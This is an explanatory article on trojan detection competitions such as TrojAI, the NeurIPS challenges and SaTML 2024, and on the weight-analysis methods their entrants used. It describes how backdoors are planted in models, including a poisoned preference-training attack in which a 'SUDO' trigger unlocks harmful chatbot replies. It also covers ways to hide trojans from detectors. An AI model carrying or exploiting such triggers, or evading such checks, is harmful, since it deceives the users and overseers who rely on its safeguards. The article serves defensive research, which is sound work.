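# Winning Methods in Trojan Detection Competitions and How Well They Transferred

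## Trojan detection competitions and how they were scored

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The label or text that the attacker wants the model to produce is called the target. A trojaned model behaves much like a clean one on other inputs, so ordinary testing usually misses the trojan.

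In several public competitions since 2020, organisers have planted trojans in neural networks, and entrants have tried either to tell the trojaned networks from clean ones or to recover the triggers. The largest series is TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The other contests ran alongside academic conferences.

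### What a trojan is

Most trojans in these contests come from poisoned training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs TrojAI's evaluations, gives the example of a traffic sign classifier. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs to the training data, each with a yellow square on it and the label "speed limit sign". The trained network classifies ordinary signs correctly but classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. The yellow square is the trigger and "speed limit sign" is the target.

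In a chatbot, the trigger can be a single word. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes an attack on the stage of training in which people mark which of a model's replies they prefer. A malicious annotator writes harmful requests, adds a secret word such as "SUDO" to the end of each, and marks the reply that complies as the better one. After training, the model still refuses harmful requests in general, but it complies with almost any that end with "SUDO".

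*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report on TrojAI (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes global triggers, which push inputs of every class to the target class, from class-conditional triggers, which affect only one source class. Some TrojAI triggers worked only in one part of the image, or only in one colour. Others were colour filters over the whole image, so there was no patch to find. A method that searches for triggers has to assume something about their form, so the organisers' choice of triggers affects which methods do well.

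The line between trojaned and clean networks is also less sharp than the definition suggests. A network that keeps misreading one class may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained. Clean networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a finished model, and can develop a trigger-like weakness by themselves during training (a natural trojan). Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout the programme. The evaluators tried to reduce them by training models to be accurate and fairly robust to adversarial examples, with partial success. In practice, "clean" means only that the organisers planted nothing, so some pattern may still make the model misbehave.

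### Judging a finished model

An entrant is roughly in the position of an organisation that has obtained a model from a vendor or a public website and wants to know whether to trust it. The entrant has the model's weights (the numerical parameters set by training) and can run the model, but has neither the training data nor any input that contains the trigger. IARPA justifies this set-up in *TrojAI*, its description of the programme, on the grounds that modern training sets are too large and too public to secure and that many developers start from a model somebody else has published. Clean inputs, which don't contain the trigger, are easier to obtain, and the Trojan Detection Challenge's 2022 *FAQ* allowed entrants to use as many clean images as they liked.

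Trojan detection is an odd classification problem because each example is itself a neural network, which the organisers have to train. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) report in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* that they trained 8,000 networks for the 2022 contest. The TrojAI evaluators produced 19,264 over the life of the programme, about half of them trojaned. The TrojAI networks ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models with 9 billion parameters. Even the larger collection is a small sample by machine learning standards, since each network has thousands to billions of parameters.

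### The contests

TrojAI ran as a series of rounds, each with its own task, models and leaderboard. It began with image classifiers in 2020, added text classifiers in 2021, and later added object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models. NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, hosted the Trojan Detection Challenge, which used image classifiers in 2022 and language models in 2023. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 trojan track, and *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (NeurIPS, 2023) lists another track on eliciting bad behaviour from a safety-trained model. Rando and colleagues held their contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *CLAS 2024* (NeurIPS, 2024) describes the Competition for LLM and Agent Safety, in which two of the three tracks concerned triggers.

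| Contest | Date | Task | Entrants received | Entrants submitted | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI detection rounds | 2020–2024 | Decide whether each model is trojaned | Labelled clean and trojaned models: 1,000 or more in the first rounds, 11 or 12 in the language-model rounds | A program that outputs a probability for each hidden model | Reese and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2022, detection | July–November 2022 | Decide whether each network is trojaned | 1,000 labelled networks | A score for each of 1,000 test networks | Mazeika and colleagues |
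| NeurIPS 2022, analysis | July–October 2022 | Name the target label, or locate the trigger patch | 500 trojaned networks per task, with the answers | A label or an image mask for each of 1,000 test networks | Mazeika and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2022, evasive trojans | July–October 2022 | Plant trojans that known detectors miss | 200 clean networks and 200 attack specifications | 200 trojaned networks | Mazeika and colleagues |
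| NeurIPS 2023, trojan track | July–November 2023 | Recover triggers | A language model of 1.4 or 6.9 billion parameters with 1,000 trojans, all 100 target texts, and the triggers for 20 of them | Triggers for the other 80 targets | Maloyan and colleagues |
| SaTML 2024 | 2024 | Find a string that unlocks harmful replies to any question | Five trojaned 7-billion-parameter models, a set of questions, and a reward model that rates how safe a reply is | One string of 5 to 15 tokens (word fragments) per model | Rando and colleagues |
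| CLAS 2024, models | 2024 | Recover triggers | A code-writing language model with hundreds of trojans, and the targets | A trigger for each target | NeurIPS |
| CLAS 2024, agents | 2024 | Recover triggers that cause malicious actions | Target actions for a trojaned agent | Triggers for those actions | NeurIPS |

In the second stage of the 2022 challenge, entrants ran their detectors on 1,000 new networks with trojans made by one of the best methods from the evasive track. Interest was considerable, though sign-up figures overstate it. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 175 participants for the 2022 detection track and 188 for the smaller-model half of the 2023 trojan track. Across all 2022 tracks, 193 teams joined but only 70 submitted anything.

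### Detecting a trojan and recovering its trigger

A trojan detector outputs one number for each model, indicating whether the model is trojaned. It can get that number right without any information about the trigger, and its developer may be unable to explain why it works. A recovered trigger is evidence that others can check by adding it to an input and looking at the model's output. But a trigger that works may not be the one the attacker planted, because a model can respond the same way to patterns nobody intended.

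The organisers handled this ambiguity differently. In 2023, half of the score depended on whether the submitted triggers produced the target text, and the other half, recall, on how closely they matched the planted triggers. At SaTML, the score depended only on the triggers' effect. Rando and colleagues appended each submitted string to a private set of questions, averaged the reward model's safety ratings of the replies, and added up the averages for the five models. The team with the lowest total won. The models track of CLAS 2024 also used success at producing the target as its core measure, according to VIPL (2025), the laboratory whose team won the track.

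The best 2022 entries were much better at detecting trojans than at recovering their triggers. On the same four image datasets, the best detector had an almost perfect score, and the best entry for naming the target label was right on 98.6% of networks. The best entry for locating the trigger patch had an intersection over union of 28.4%. This is the area where the predicted and true patches overlap, divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect answer gets 100%. Mazeika and colleagues caution that 100% may be unattainable, since an attack can insert extra triggers by accident. However, they had trained the networks to ignore incorrect triggers, which should have made the planted patch the right answer in most cases.

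Language-model competitions have focused almost entirely on recovery. Entrants in the 2023 challenge, at SaTML and in the CLAS trigger tracks knew that the models were trojaned, and in the 2023 and CLAS model tracks they also had the target texts. A buyer with a suspect chatbot has neither piece of information. Among these contests, only TrojAI had entrants decide whether language models were trojaned, in one round with 12 test models and another with 136.

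### Training, test and holdout models

TrojAI's evaluators divided the models of a typical round into three sets. They published the training models with labels so that teams could build and calibrate detectors. They kept the test models hidden and used them to compute the leaderboard score. A team could submit roughly every 12 hours, so it could repeatedly adjust its detector to raise its score and end up overfitting the test set. The evaluators kept a second hidden set, the holdout models, to catch this. A detector that scores lower on the holdout set than on the test set has probably overfit the test models.

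The image round of June 2020 had 1,000 training, 100 test and 100 holdout models. A text round in April 2021 had 480 test and 480 holdout models but only 48 training models, because the programme was deliberately shrinking the training sets. The two language-model detection rounds of 2024 had no holdout set.

The organisers made the holdout models for the same round as the test models and in the same way. A good holdout score is therefore evidence that a detector has not overfitted to particular models, but not that it would still work on a different architecture, task or trigger type. In *Results*, its guide to the leaderboard, NIST likewise warns that scores reflect performance on one specific dataset and do not indicate the general quality of a detection algorithm.

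TrojAI also used sequestered evaluation, in which the hidden test models never left NIST's machines. Teams submitted their detectors in containers, files that bundle a program with the software it needs, and NIST ran these without a network connection. Reese and colleagues considered sending the test models to researchers instead. The researchers could then have supervised their own code, which often breaks when it runs unattended, but they could also have inspected the models by hand, and the programme's goal was to develop automatic tools.

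The 2022 NeurIPS challenge used a looser format, in which entrants received the test networks without labels and uploaded their predictions. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page limits entrants to five submissions a day on a validation set of 1,000 further networks, and five in total on the test set. The cap made trial and error against the test labels hard, but teams could still study the unlabelled test networks as a group before answering, which TrojAI's entrants could not do. The organisers also banned entrants from training additional trojaned networks, since that would have favoured teams with more computing power. They relied on an honour system and checks of the winners' code to enforce the ban.

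### AUC and cross-entropy loss

Detection leaderboards mostly use two measures. One is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC). It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. With 50 models of each kind there are 2,500 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.95 means that 2,375 of them are in the right order. With six of each there are only 36 pairs, and a single swapped pair changes the AUC by almost 0.03, so AUC figures from the smallest rounds are rough.

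Cross-entropy loss applies to stated probabilities. If *p* is the detector's probability that a model is trojaned, and *y* is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, the loss on that model is

−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)],

and the score is the average over all models. In other words, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the truth. Lower is better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores ln 2, or 0.693. There is no upper limit, because the loss goes to infinity as the probability given to the truth goes to zero.

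Suppose a detector is right on 95 of 100 models and is equally confident about all of them. The loss then depends heavily on how confident it is:

| Outputs | Loss per correct answer | Loss per wrong answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.010 | 4.61 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.051 | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| Within 10⁻¹² of 1 or 0 | almost 0 | 27.6 | 1.4 |

All three rows have the same decisions and the same AUC, which is 0.95 if half of the models are trojaned. But the detector in the last row has about twice the loss of a detector that has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every model.

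The middle row is the best available, since the average loss is lowest when the stated confidence equals the actual share of correct answers. This match is called calibration. Clipping is a crude way to get closer to it. The team picks a floor and a ceiling, such as 0.05 and 0.95, and moves any output beyond them back to the limit. This slightly raises the loss on each correct answer and makes it much lower on each confident mistake.

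According to Reese and colleagues, the early TrojAI detectors were reasonably accurate when outputs of 0.5 or more were counted as "trojaned", but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Cross-entropy was the main measure at the time, so teams spent significant effort on calibration and soon learned to clip extreme probabilities. To pass Round 1, an entry needed a loss below 0.3465, half of what constant answers of 0.5 would give. On a set of 100 models, one wrong answer within 10⁻¹² of certainty adds 0.28 to the average loss, which is most of the amount allowed. In the notice that closed the round, TrojAI (2020) reported a loss of 0.225 and an AUC of 0.971 for the top entry on the holdout set. The 95% confidence interval on the loss was about 0.1, much larger than the 0.008 gap between that entry and the next, which came from the same team.

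The programme eventually made AUC its primary measure in order to compare how well detectors separate trojaned from clean models without also grading their calibration. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them doesn't change it, though heavy clipping can lower it slightly by turning ordered pairs into ties. Early leaderboards ranked by loss therefore need some care, because a team could move up by choosing a better ceiling for its scores even if its detector found the same trojans.

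Cross-entropy is still useful for judging transfer because it rises sharply when a detector becomes less accurate but stays confident. If the detector in the first row of the table were right on only 80 of 100 unfamiliar models, its loss would jump from 0.24 to 0.93, well above the 0.693 from predicting 0.5 for every model. Its AUC would fall only to 0.80, which still looks respectable.

A buyer cannot use either score alone to decide whether a particular model is safe to use. AUC does not supply a cut-off, and a detector calibrated on a contest's models gives probabilities that assume about half of models are trojaned. If only 1 in 100 models in circulation were trojaned, a detector that correctly classified 95% of trojaned models and 95% of clean ones would raise about five false alarms for every trojan it caught.

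### The main methods

Reese and colleagues name weight analysis and trigger inversion as the two main strategies from TrojAI, and the other contests add variants. Weight analysis looks for signs of a trojan in the model's parameters without running the model, usually with a meta-classifier (a classifier whose input describes a whole model). Response-based classifiers feed the model chosen inputs and train a meta-classifier on its outputs or gradients. Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that makes the model behave as if trojaned, then measures how unusual that pattern is. Combined detectors merge the outputs of several methods, or apply different methods to different kinds of model.

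## Classifiers trained on model weights

To build a weight-analysis detector, a developer starts with a set of models labelled clean or trojaned, converts each model's weights into a fixed-length list of numbers (the features), and trains a classifier to predict the label from these features. For a new model, the detector computes the same features and outputs a probability that the model is trojaned. The developer needs no input data and doesn't have to guess what the trigger looks like.

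A classifier trained on weights can only work if planting a trojan changes the weights in some regular way. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the size of the weights did not distinguish trojaned from clean image classifiers in TrojAI's September 2022 round, although a trojaned network might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small pattern. They measured size with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a tensor, a block of weights of which a network has roughly one or two per layer. The average norms of clean and trojaned models overlapped so much that a cut-off on them was right only half the time, which is no better than guessing.

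The norms did contain some information, though. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) given the norm of every tensor separately correctly classified 64% of held-out models. The useful information was in some combination of layers that nobody had predicted, which is a good reason to learn the signature from labelled models instead of testing for a suspected one.

### Summary statistics as features

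The team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) described each tensor by a set of statistics. Reese and colleagues list the minimum, maximum, mean, median, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis (how heavy a distribution's tails are), along with histograms and several norms. These statistics depend only on a tensor's values, not their arrangement.

Other features describe a tensor's structure as a matrix. Every matrix has singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly it stretches its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The stable rank summarises how many directions matter:

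stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

A matrix with singular values 3, 3 and 3 has a stable rank of 3. With singular values 3, 0.3 and 0.3, the stable rank is 1.02 because one direction dominates. Spectral entropy also measures this concentration. It is −Σ *πᵢ* ln *πᵢ*, where *πᵢ* is the *i*th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. The entropy is zero when only one singular value is nonzero and highest when all are equal. These measures may help detect trojans because a trojan links one pattern to one response, which could add a strong direction to the matrix.

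Convolutional layers complicate this because their weights form a four-dimensional block, which the detector has to reshape into a matrix before computing singular values. The singular values depend on how the block is reshaped, but the mean and histogram don't. ICSI also had to choose between computing features for a whole layer and for each channel, such as the red, green and blue inputs of an image classifier. Features for single channels often show differences that a whole-layer average hides, but there are many more of them, and a classifier with many features overfits easily when it has few training models. ICSI passed the features to random forests or gradient boosting machines, which build decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors.

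Perspecta–IUB, a team from the contractor Perspecta and Indiana University Bloomington, used a shorter list of features: the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of each tensor, one histogram of the weights and another of their absolute values, and the largest singular values of the convolutional layers. The team tried a small fully connected network, InceptionTime and ROCKET as classifiers. InceptionTime runs convolutions of several widths along the feature list, so it can detect patterns at several scales. ROCKET is very fast because it applies random convolutions that need no training and fits only a linear classifier on top.

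ICSI's detector had an AUC of at least 0.95 in five of the seven rounds from Round 12 to Round 18, which covered malware detectors, game-playing agents and question-answering models as well as object detectors. Its AUC was 0.75 in the object-detection round of February 2023 and 0.72 in the last malware round. Its cross-entropy loss in that malware round was 0.97, worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. Reese and colleagues attribute the uneven losses to occasional mistakes made with high confidence.

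### Linear weight classification

Summary statistics discard most of the information in a model's weights. Huster and colleagues, most of them at the contractor Peraton Labs, asked whether the raw weights could be used instead. They treated each model as a point in a space with millions of dimensions, one for each weight, and looked for a flat boundary separating the trojaned models from the clean ones.

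Coordinate number 5,000 has to be the same weight in every model, so the method needs a separate classifier for each architecture. Models with different numbers of classes differ in the size of their final layer, and in that case the detector leaves those tensors out. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. Subtract the reference model, tensor by tensor. In most TrojAI rounds, all models of one architecture started from the same public model.
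2. Divide each tensor by the standard deviation of its entries.
3. Fit a separate classifier to each tensor, measure its AUC on held-out training models, and keep the 25 tensors with the best averages.
4. Flatten those tensors into one long list of weights.
5. For each weight, compute the AUC it would have as a detector by itself, and keep the 1,000 weights with the largest |AUC − 0.5|.
6. Fit a logistic regression to the 1,000 weights.

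The logistic regression computes a weighted sum *s* of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the probability 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). It has one setting to tune, the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. For each candidate value, Huster and colleagues ran 30 trials with a random 10% of the training models held out, and kept the value with the lowest cross-entropy loss.

Subtracting the reference model helps because it is combined with step 2. On its own, subtraction moves every point by the same amount, so a flat boundary that separated the points before can move with them. Suppose three reference weights are 0.50, −0.30 and 0.10, and fine-tuning changes them to 0.51, −0.31 and 0.12. The standard deviation of the new weights is about 0.33, nearly all of it inherited from the reference model, so dividing by it leaves the changes tiny. The differences are 0.01, −0.01 and 0.02, with a standard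 deviation of about 0.012, and dividing by that gives 0.8, −0.8 and 1.6. A model whose weights changed twice as much in the same direction would give the same three numbers, so the result keeps the pattern of the fine-tuning but not its overall size.

Step 3 stops large tensors from crowding out small ones. A normalisation layer might have 64 parameters, while a word embedding table might have 20 million. Even if the 64 are the most informative, some of the 20 million will look more informative by chance, and those could fill all 1,000 places.

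Step 5 can also select weights by chance. A weight that is higher in the trojaned model in 80% of pairs has an AUC of 0.8, and one that is lower in 80% of pairs has an AUC of 0.2. Both score 0.3 and both are useful, since the logistic regression can give the second a negative coefficient. But with 25 clean and 25 trojaned training models and 10 million weights unrelated to trojans, more than 1,000 of those weights would have an AUC above 0.8 or below 0.2 by chance. A real signal has to be stronger than that or spread over many weights. Otherwise, the selected features will be mostly noise.

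The method generally needed about 50 training models per architecture. TrojAI's Round 9 had 210 training models, but they covered nine combinations of task and architecture, leaving about 23 for each classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. When Huster and colleagues added the round's test models to the training data and evaluated on the holdout models, every classifier reached an AUC of at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77. Text models remained hard to classify even with the extra data.

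Huster and colleagues also submitted versions with individual steps removed or changed. The AUC scores on the TrojAI leaderboard were:

| Round and task | Base method | No reference subtraction | No tensor selection | Sorted tensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
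| 14, game-playing agents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 16, game-playing agents | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Reference subtraction and tensor selection each added as much as 0.07. Subtraction made no difference in the two game-playing rounds, as expected, because those networks started from random weights and had no reference model. In Round 13, where the test models had different triggers from the training models, no version did much better than guessing, and the base method's loss of 1.14 means it gave high probabilities to wrong answers.

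Some of the better AUC figures also came with poor losses. In Round 16 the base method had an AUC of 0.89, but its loss was 0.69, about what a detector gets by assigning every model a probability of 0.5.

One simple procedure did impressively well on object detectors, street-sign classifiers, question-answering models and game-playing agents, even though most competing teams adapted their methods to each round. The comparison involved some hindsight, though, because Huster and colleagues tried seven configurations and chose as their base the one that was most reliable on these same rounds.

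### Why the order of hidden units matters

The last column of the table concerns a problem with comparing weights by position. Suppose a network has one input *x*, three hidden units and one output. The weights into the hidden units are 0.2, 0.9 and −0.5, and the weights from those units to the output are 1, 2 and 3. Each hidden unit passes on its value if that value is positive, and zero otherwise. For *x* = 1, the output is 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0 = 2.0.

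Listing the same units in a different order gives incoming weights of 0.9, −0.5 and 0.2 and outgoing weights of 2, 3 and 1. The output is again 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.0. The two networks give the same output for every *x*, because each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights and the order of the terms doesn't change the sum.

The same is true of networks of any size. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, write the reordering as a permutation matrix *P*. Replacing a layer's weight matrix *W* with *PW*, and the next layer's matrix *V* with *VP*ᵀ, does not change the network's function. A network with *L* hidden layers of *n* units each has (*n*!)^*L* equivalent arrangements. A layer of three units has 6 possible orders, and a layer of 64 units has more than 10⁸⁹.

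Training from random weights is equally likely to produce any arrangement of the units. In the example, the first weight is 0.2 in one network and 0.9 in the other, so a linear classifier would treat the networks as different even though they compute the same thing. Across a training set, each position holds the weights of unrelated units, and any trace of a trojan appears in a different place in each network.

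Sorting the weights of each tensor by size removes the problem. Both lists of incoming weights become −0.5, 0.2, 0.9. If a trojan raised the 0.9 to 1.4, the 1.4 would always come last in the sorted list, where a linear classifier can detect it, whereas it could be anywhere in an unsorted list. A sorted tensor is in effect a very fine-grained histogram, so this version of linear classification resembles the ICSI and Perspecta–IUB detectors more than it first appears to.

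Sorting also loses information about which weights belong to the same unit. If the outgoing weights in the example were 3, 2 and 1 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the output for *x* = 1 would be 2.4 instead of 2.0, but the sorted tensors would be identical.

Huster and colleagues compared the two versions on models from the 2022 NeurIPS challenge, all trained from random weights, and on the TrojAI Round 11 image classifiers, which all started from public models. They had labels for only the 250 training models per task in the NeurIPS challenge, so they repeatedly held out 10% of those and averaged the results.

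| Models | Starting point | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022, MNIST (handwritten digits) | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| NeurIPS 2022, CIFAR-10 (objects) | Random weights | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| NeurIPS 2022, CIFAR-100 (objects) | Random weights | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| NeurIPS 2022, GTSRB (traffic signs) | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI Round 11, MobileNet | Public model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
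| TrojAI Round 11, ResNet | Public model | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI Round 11, vision transformer | Public model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The two halves of the table are consistent given the models' different starting weights. Fine-tuning makes fairly small changes to a network whose units already have their roles, so, as Song and Zheng explain, unit 17 in one fine-tuned copy still corresponds to unit 17 in another. Sorting disrupts this alignment. Networks trained from random starting weights have no such alignment for sorting to disrupt.

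The CIFAR-100 networks are an exception, since the unsorted method was already perfect on them. This may be because these trojans shifted most weights of some tensor in the same direction, which would show up at every position regardless of the units' order.

The evidence that sorting harms detection on fine-tuned models is less consistent than the seven rows suggest. On the Round 11 leaderboard, the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99. In the question-answering round, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81, but a sorted version that divided by the standard deviation of the whole model instead of each tensor scored 0.95. When Huster and colleagues left out the reference subtraction, sorting helped slightly in Round 10 (from 0.90 to 0.92), Round 11 (from 0.97 to 0.98) and Round 15 (from 0.90 to 0.91).

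The main drawback of sorting may be that it loses much of the benefit of having a reference model. A change of +0.01 in a particular weight of a particular unit can be informative, but much less so after sorting mixes it with a million other changes. A developer who knows that the models share a public ancestor should probably subtract that ancestor's weights and keep the original order. For networks trained from scratch, sorting is close to essential, and it also helped Huster and colleagues' detector handle a new trigger type in a small experiment on clothing images.

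### Networks that ignore the order of units

Sorting is a crude way to make a detector's output independent of order. SRI International, another TrojAI team, tried to build this property into the classifier and have it learn which order-independent features to use.

The team began with functions of a short list of numbers. A general second-order polynomial in *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ has 13 coefficients: a constant, three for the single terms and nine for the products. If reordering the inputs must not change the result, the three single terms must share one coefficient, and the products have only two, one for squares such as *x*₁² and one for mixed products such as *x*₁*x*₂. The polynomial then has four coefficients and depends only on Σ*xᵢ*, Σ*xᵢ*² and (Σ*xᵢ*)². With *N* inputs it still has four, while an unrestricted polynomial has *N*² + *N* + 1.

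Weight matrices need a richer version because their rows and columns can be reordered separately. SRI found that suitable terms, such as *XX*ᵀ*X*, come from multiplying copies of the matrix together and summing over shared indices. Reordering the rows and columns of *X* reorders those of *XX*ᵀ*X* in the same way and leaves the average of its entries unchanged. The singular values of *XX*ᵀ*X* are the cubes of those of *X*, so a network built from such terms can use the same kind of information as the hand-made spectral features and can in principle learn other features. SRI alternated these operations with ordinary trainable layers and averaged at the end.

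In practice the networks rarely scored best. Most of SRI's entries used 100-bin histograms of each layer's weights and eigenvalues instead of the raw weights, and treated the layers as an unordered set, in the hope that the detector would work on unfamiliar architectures. This version had an AUC of 0.98 on the game-playing agents of July 2023 and 0.88 on the object detectors of August 2022. On the September 2022 image classifiers it scored 0.68, compared with 0.99 for linear weight classification. Reese and colleagues suggest that the histograms were too coarse and that ignoring the order of the layers was too strong an assumption. The second explanation seems right, since a network's layers have a fixed sequence and different functions.

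The version that used raw weights ran out of memory on a 24 GB graphics card when given ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, so SRI could test it only on the small PDF malware detectors of December 2022. It scored 0.80 there, against 0.67 for SRI's own histograms. That is some evidence for learned features, but ICSI's hand-made statistics scored 0.99 in the same round. With a few hundred training models at most, a flexible network may have too little data to find features that a statistician can specify in advance.

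### An outlier test on the final layer

In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) started from reasoning about where a trojan should leave a mark, and did not train a classifier.

The final layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. It multiplies each row by the vector **z** of features from the layer before, and the class with the highest result wins. During training, row *i* changes on average by

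η E[(*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*) **z**],

where η is the learning rate, *yᵢ* is 1 if the example has label *i* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷᵢ* is the probability the network gave to class *i*. The bracket is positive only for examples with label *i*. Each row therefore adds up the features of its own class and subtracts those of the others.

Poisoned training changes this for one row. The attacker has put the trigger on pictures from every class and labelled them all as the target class, so training adds features from every class to the target's row. In most image classifiers the features come out of a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so **z** has no negative entries. The additions therefore increase the weights in the target's row, and its average weight should be noticeably higher than those of the other rows.

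The argument depends on both assumptions. If features could be negative, the additions could cancel out. And if the trigger affects only one source class, as some TrojAI triggers did, the target's row gains the features of just one extra class and may not stand out.

To decide whether the highest row is an outlier, Fields and colleagues used Dixon's Q test. They computed the average weight of each row and then

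*Q* = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest).

Suppose a network has eight classes, with a largest row average of 0.08, a second largest of 0.01 and a smallest of −0.02. *Q* is 0.07/0.10, or 0.7. For eight classes, a value above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence. The test also identifies the likely target class, which the other weight methods don't do. Reese and colleagues describe row sums, which give the same *Q* because all rows have the same length.

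Fields and colleagues tested 174 trojaned and 502 clean image classifiers from an early TrojAI round. For patch triggers, a cut-off of 0.38 missed 2% of trojaned models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. For colour-filter triggers, the paper gives conflicting miss rates at a false-alarm rate of 9%, with 2% in the text and 16% in the table of error rates. Fields and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the same models on which they measured the error rates, so performance on new models could be worse. Models with more poisoned training data tended to have higher values of *Q*, so trojaned models with less of it are harder to catch.

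The method failed on one age-classification network. The trojan raised the target row's average, as the method assumes, but that row had started unusually low, so the increase only brought it closer to the others. A test on a single model cannot distinguish a normal row from a low one that has been raised. A collection of labelled models helps set the cut-off, because the natural variation between rows depends on the architecture and the data.

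Fields and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could hide the outlier. They added a penalty during training for any gap between the average weight of the target's row and that of the whole layer, and the outlier disappeared. Performance dropped only slightly. The trigger worked on 98.3% of inputs, down from 99.1%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 97.6% to 95.8%. They point out that this attack leaves an artificial-looking cluster of small negative weights in the target's row. A defender would have to know to look for that cluster, though.

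The signature did not carry over to language models of code. In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) examined models that judge whether a program is vulnerable or whether two pieces of code are clones. Dixon's test is useless with two classes, because the second-largest row is also the smallest and *Q* is always 1, so they compared the distributions of the two rows' weights instead. They found no shift towards the target class, even when they froze every layer except the last during poisoning, which should have concentrated the trojan in that layer.

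Their explanations are that the models are larger, which spreads the trojan over more weights, and that triggers such as a line of dead code are subtler than a coloured patch. The missing ReLU may matter too. The final layer of a transformer classifier often receives features that can be negative, in which case the UCSD argument gives no reason to expect a shift.

### Trojans in language-model adapters

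The most recent work applies weight classifiers to LoRA adapters, small add-ons for language models that people share online. An adapter contains two narrow matrices, *B* and *A*, for each weight matrix it modifies, and their product *BA* is the change to that matrix. The adapter therefore provides the difference from the reference model, which linear weight classification otherwise has to compute by subtraction.

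*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) used only 20 features, made up of five statistics for the change to each of four matrices in one layer: the largest singular value, its share of the total, the spectral entropy, the Frobenius norm and the kurtosis. A logistic regression on these features classified all 100 test adapters correctly for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

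The detectors scored perfectly, but the test was fairly easy. Each base model had its own detector, trained on 500 labelled adapters, and the poisoned test adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as the training ones. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple norms of *BA* perfectly separated clean from trojaned adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' experiments, however, the Frobenius norm was the weakest of the five statistics, with an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61 when used alone. Both results can be right if the most revealing statistic depends on how the adapters were trained. A detector trained on one group's adapters may therefore be partly detecting that group's training method.

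### Speed and the missing trigger

Once trained, weight classifiers run quickly. ICSI's detector took 613 seconds for all the models in the PDF malware round and 1,002 seconds for those in the second game-playing round. But it took over 34 hours for the February 2023 object detectors, because ICSI extracted far more features and computed the singular values of many tensors.

Trigger inversion requires a new search for every model. Reese and colleagues report that several older inversion tools would have taken an average of 50 hours per object detector in Round 10, where the limit was 10 minutes. A newer tool needed a few hundred seconds, which is still slow for anyone with thousands of models to check.

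Weight analysis needs a training set of labelled models, which takes a lot of work to build. The contest organisers supplied one, but a buyer with one suspect model would have to train dozens of similar networks, half of them with trojans like the attacker's, without knowing what kind of trojan the attacker used. Even TrojAI's language-model rounds supplied only 11 or 12 labelled models, well short of the 50 or so that linear classification needs.

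A more basic objection is that a weight classifier does not produce a trigger. A vendor accused of selling a trojaned model could reasonably ask to see one, and the buyer would have none to show and would not know which inputs to block.

Perspecta–IUB's answer is to screen models with the weight classifier, then run trigger inversion on those it flags. If 1 in 100 models is trojaned, a classifier that correctly labels 95% of trojaned models and 95% of clean ones would flag about 59 models out of 1,000. At five minutes per model, inversion would take about 5 hours on the flagged models, compared with 83 hours on all 1,000.

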